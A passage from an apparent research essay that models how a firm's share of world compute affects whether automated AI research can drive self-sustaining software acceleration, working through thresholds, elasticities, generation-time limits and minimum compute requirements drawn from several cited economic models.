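| 1.05 | 20 times |
| 1.2 | 5 times |
| 1.4 | 2.5 times |
| 1.9 | 1.1 times |

Since X is proportional to both the number of chips and the quality of the software, this minimum applies to the two multiplied together. A firm with a tenth of the chips and the same staff reaches it if its software is ten times as good.

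Suppose two such firms start with the same software, and r = 1.2 (λ = 0.6, β = 0.5). The larger firm's AI systems do five times as much research as its staff, so its software growth rate starts rising at once. The smaller firm's systems do half as much research as its staff. Its software growth rate falls by 27% while the software improves tenfold, then starts rising. If the software at first doubles every 4.5 months, this takes about 19 months. In this model, having less compute delays acceleration but doesn't prevent it, because even human researchers working alone keep improving the software, though at a falling rate.

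Full automation would probably put a leading firm far above this minimum. By the earlier estimate, a firm with 10% of world compute could run 1.5–4.5 million automated researchers, or 300–900 per human employee, assuming a staff of roughly 5,000. If r = 1.2, the firm would need only 25,000 automated researchers to reach the minimum. At the lower estimate, running them would take about 27,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.17% of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

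That minimum depends on how much compute it takes to run an expert-level system. If each automated researcher needed 100 times as much compute, the minimum would be 2.7 million H100-equivalents, or 17% of the world's stock, and no laboratory had that much at the end of 2025. So the minimum could exclude every firm at first, although it would fall if these systems came to need less compute.

### When AI cannot do every task

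The calculation above assumes that AI systems can do everything the staff does. Tadepalli drops this assumption and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. People must do the remaining tasks, and because the tasks depend on one another, doing some very quickly cannot fully make up for delays in others.

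Let η be the percentage by which efficiency rises when the software level rises by 1%, and μ the percentage by which the human-only fraction of tasks shrinks. With σ now the elasticity of substitution between tasks, self-sustaining acceleration requires both

**λη/β > 1** and **λμ/[(1 − σ)β] > 1**

Neither condition depends on how many chips or staff the firm has. If efficiency improves too slowly, the firm spreads a nearly fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. If capability improves too slowly, the tasks that people still do limit the overall pace. A one-time addition of chips can't correct either failure for long, because it doesn't change how fast efficiency or capability improves.

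Chips still affect the pace. Suppose AI can do 90% of tasks and σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's central value. Unlimited AI labour would then raise research output to at most 0.1^(−1/0.39) ≈ 366 times what the staff could produce alone. Output is about 269 times as high with 3,000 times as much AI labour as human labour, and 128 times as high with 300 times as much. If λ = 0.6, that tenfold cut in AI labour reduces the pace to (128 / 269)^0.6 ≈ 64% of its previous level, compared with 25% in the basic equation.

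In the long run, the importance of compute depends on whether efficiency or capability improves more slowly. If efficiency does, research output becomes proportional to the firm's chips, and the factor s^λ applies again. If capability does, research output eventually depends on the staff and not on the chips, so a small firm with a good staff would lose little.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency is the tighter constraint. Efficiency recently grew at a continuous rate of about 0.92 a year and research staff at 0.86, so the return is 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). The return for capability is 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22), based on METR's time horizons and the lengths of the tasks behind them, which suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Both conditions hold in 49% of 200,000 simulations, but Tadepalli warns against treating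 this as the probability of a takeoff.

An efficiency return of 1.07 is barely above the threshold of 1 for self-sustaining acceleration. Once AI can do nearly every task but people can still help with all of them, the model reduces to the fixed-workforce case, and the firm needs 1 / 0.07 ≈ 14 times as much AI labour as human labour before its growth rate rises. The estimate also leaves out experiment compute. Including it means dividing by 1.15, the earlier growth rate for OpenAI's staff and experiments combined, which lowers the return to 0.92 / 1.15 = 0.80. Even this figure assumes that better software will reduce the compute needed for experiments as well as for AI researchers.

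### Where a stricter minimum could come from

A firm with too few chips may be unable to develop better software if experiments have a minimum useful size. The analysis so far has ignored this limit and assumed that better software can always make up for missing chips. In the earlier example, a test at 1% of the size of a world-scale training run takes 2.88 million chip-days. A firm that gives 40% of its chips to experiments needs 0.5% of the world's compute to finish one such test in 90 days, and 5% to finish ten. If every worthwhile improvement required a test of this size, a firm with far less than 0.5% could not sustain acceleration.

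Barnett's catalogue of past innovations suggests that a minimum compute requirement is too strict, because many of those innovations needed very little compute. A small firm could work on ideas like these while a larger firm tested the rest, although the small firm might run out of ideas that need little compute sooner.

Training the first automated researcher sets another minimum. A firm with less training compute needs better software to train one, which leaves fewer software improvements to make afterward. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, returns fall from 1.2 to zero over 11 orders of magnitude of software progress. A firm with a tenth of the reference developer's training compute has used one of those orders of magnitude by the time it has an automated researcher, so its returns start at 1.2 × 10/11 ≈ 1.09. With a hundredth of the compute, they start at 1.2 × 9/11 ≈ 0.98, which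 is below 1, so acceleration never begins.

The minimum in this example is about 1.5% of the reference developer's compute. It would be 10% if the limits of software were six powers of ten away and 0.2% if they were 16 away, the two ends of Davidson and Houlden's range. A firm could get around the minimum by training for longer or by obtaining another developer's model. Still, this is a better reason to expect a minimum than anything in the basic equation, because waiting for better software doesn't help a firm whose returns have already fallen below 1.

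### Limits on parallel work and on training time

A limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once affects large firms first. In the earlier example, the limit is 5 million automated researchers with current tools, and a 10% firm can run only 3 million. Suppose the limit rises in proportion to A^0.6, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4. A developer with all the world's compute has already reached the limit, so its growth rate is proportional to A^(0.36 − 0.4), or A^(−0.04), and slowly falls. The 10% firm is still below the limit, so its growth rate rises in proportion to A^0.2.

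Under these assumptions, no amount of compute makes acceleration last. The 10% firm starts out growing at 74% of the larger firm's rate, but its growth is speeding up while the larger firm's is slowing down. By A = 3.6 the 10% firm has also reached the limit, and both then grow at the same, slowly falling rate.

Training also takes time, and a run of a given size takes longer on fewer chips. Ord calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the generation time. Each pass adds a finite amount to A, so A can approach infinity by some date only if infinitely many passes happen before then. If the first pass takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, they all fit into two years. But if the passes take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total time grows without limit, so A stays finite at every date, however much each pass adds.

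Ord doesn't discuss firm size, but the argument can be extended to it. If every pass takes ten times as long on a tenth of the chips, then in the example where the passes fit into two years, they would take 20, which is still finite. If the total were infinite, making every pass ten times faster wouldn't make it finite. A smaller share therefore delays this kind of explosion but doesn't change whether one is possible.

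Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If they can't, firms of any size would be unable to grow towards infinity in a finite time, but self-sustaining acceleration would still be possible because it only requires a rising growth rate. For example, if A grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it could continue that pattern without ever reaching infinity. But if each generation improved the software by a constant percentage, the growth rate would stop rising once generation times were as short as possible.

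The larger developer would reach that point with less efficient software. Suppose a training run takes nine days with all the world's chips and 90 days at the 10% firm, and no useful run can take less than three. The larger developer reaches three days once training is three times as efficient, and the 10% firm once it is 30 times as efficient. Once both have reached three days, the extra chips no longer shorten the loop, although they still allow larger training runs and more experiments.

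### Is the loop strong enough today?

All these models start from assumptions about full or rapidly spreading automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a condition that researchers can test earlier. It follows a small improvement around the loop and multiplies three elasticities, each giving the percentage change in one quantity for a 1% change in another:

**(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software) > 1**

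The paper's rough calibration sets the return to research at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index and sets the response of capability to software at 6.5. For acceleration to sustain itself, the remaining elasticity, the response of research productivity to capability, must then be above 1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15. This means each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

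The available evidence suggests that the speedup from using AI grows by about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the gain from using AI was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff later reported working about four times as fast, which works out to about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold speedup over those 16 points (1.15^16 ≈ 9.4). The fourfold figure is probably too high, since staff were assessing themselves and their own tasks are only part of research.

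But the threshold depends heavily on how fast software has improved. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months, or about 6.3-fold a year. If research inputs still triple each year, the return becomes ln 6.3 / ln 3 ≈ 1.7, and the threshold falls to 1 / (1.7 × 6.5) ≈ 9%. The same evidence then puts the loop at the point where acceleration begins. The calibration is therefore weak evidence that the condition is not yet met, and it covers a period when people still did much of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also predicts that the gain per point is rising.

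The elasticities can change with a firm's size, even though s doesn't appear in the formula. If a firm chooses the cheapest mix of inputs, the response of research effort to capability is γ times the fraction of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. γ measures the value of a more capable model relative to that of more copies, and estimates from older data range from 0.15 to 0.3. At the top of that range, running AI researchers would have to take up about half of research spending (0.15 / 0.3) for the response to reach the 15% threshold.

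Suppose a large firm spends 10% of its research budget on staff, 35% on experiments and 55% on running AI researchers. A smaller firm has the same staff but a tenth of the compute. For every 10 it spends on staff, it spends 3.5 on experiments and 5.5 on AI researchers, so AI researchers take up 5.5 / 19 ≈ 29% of its budget. With γ = 0.3, the response is about 0.17 at the large firm and 0.09 at the small one, so only the large firm passes. These budgets are invented, and a firm whose AI systems could replace its staff might not keep so many people. The example gives the same result as the fixed-workforce model, in which AI labour has to dominate before the loop can sustain itself.

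Methods that only help in large training runs also change the result. An appendix to the paper considers an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where T is training compute and A is the software level in matching units. Better software raises capability until A reaches T, after which capability stays at T². A firm with a tenth of the training compute stalls at a tenth of the software level and a hundredth of the capability. A firm that starts with A above T gets no feedback, so in this case self-sustaining acceleration does require a minimum amount of compute.

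Past progress seems to have depended at least partly on larger training runs, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest efficiency gains of the past decade grew with the size of the run. But the appendix suggests that researchers may have found such methods because compute was growing and they wanted to improve large runs. Automated researchers at a firm with a fixed stock of chips would have more reason to look for methods that work at the scale those chips can support.
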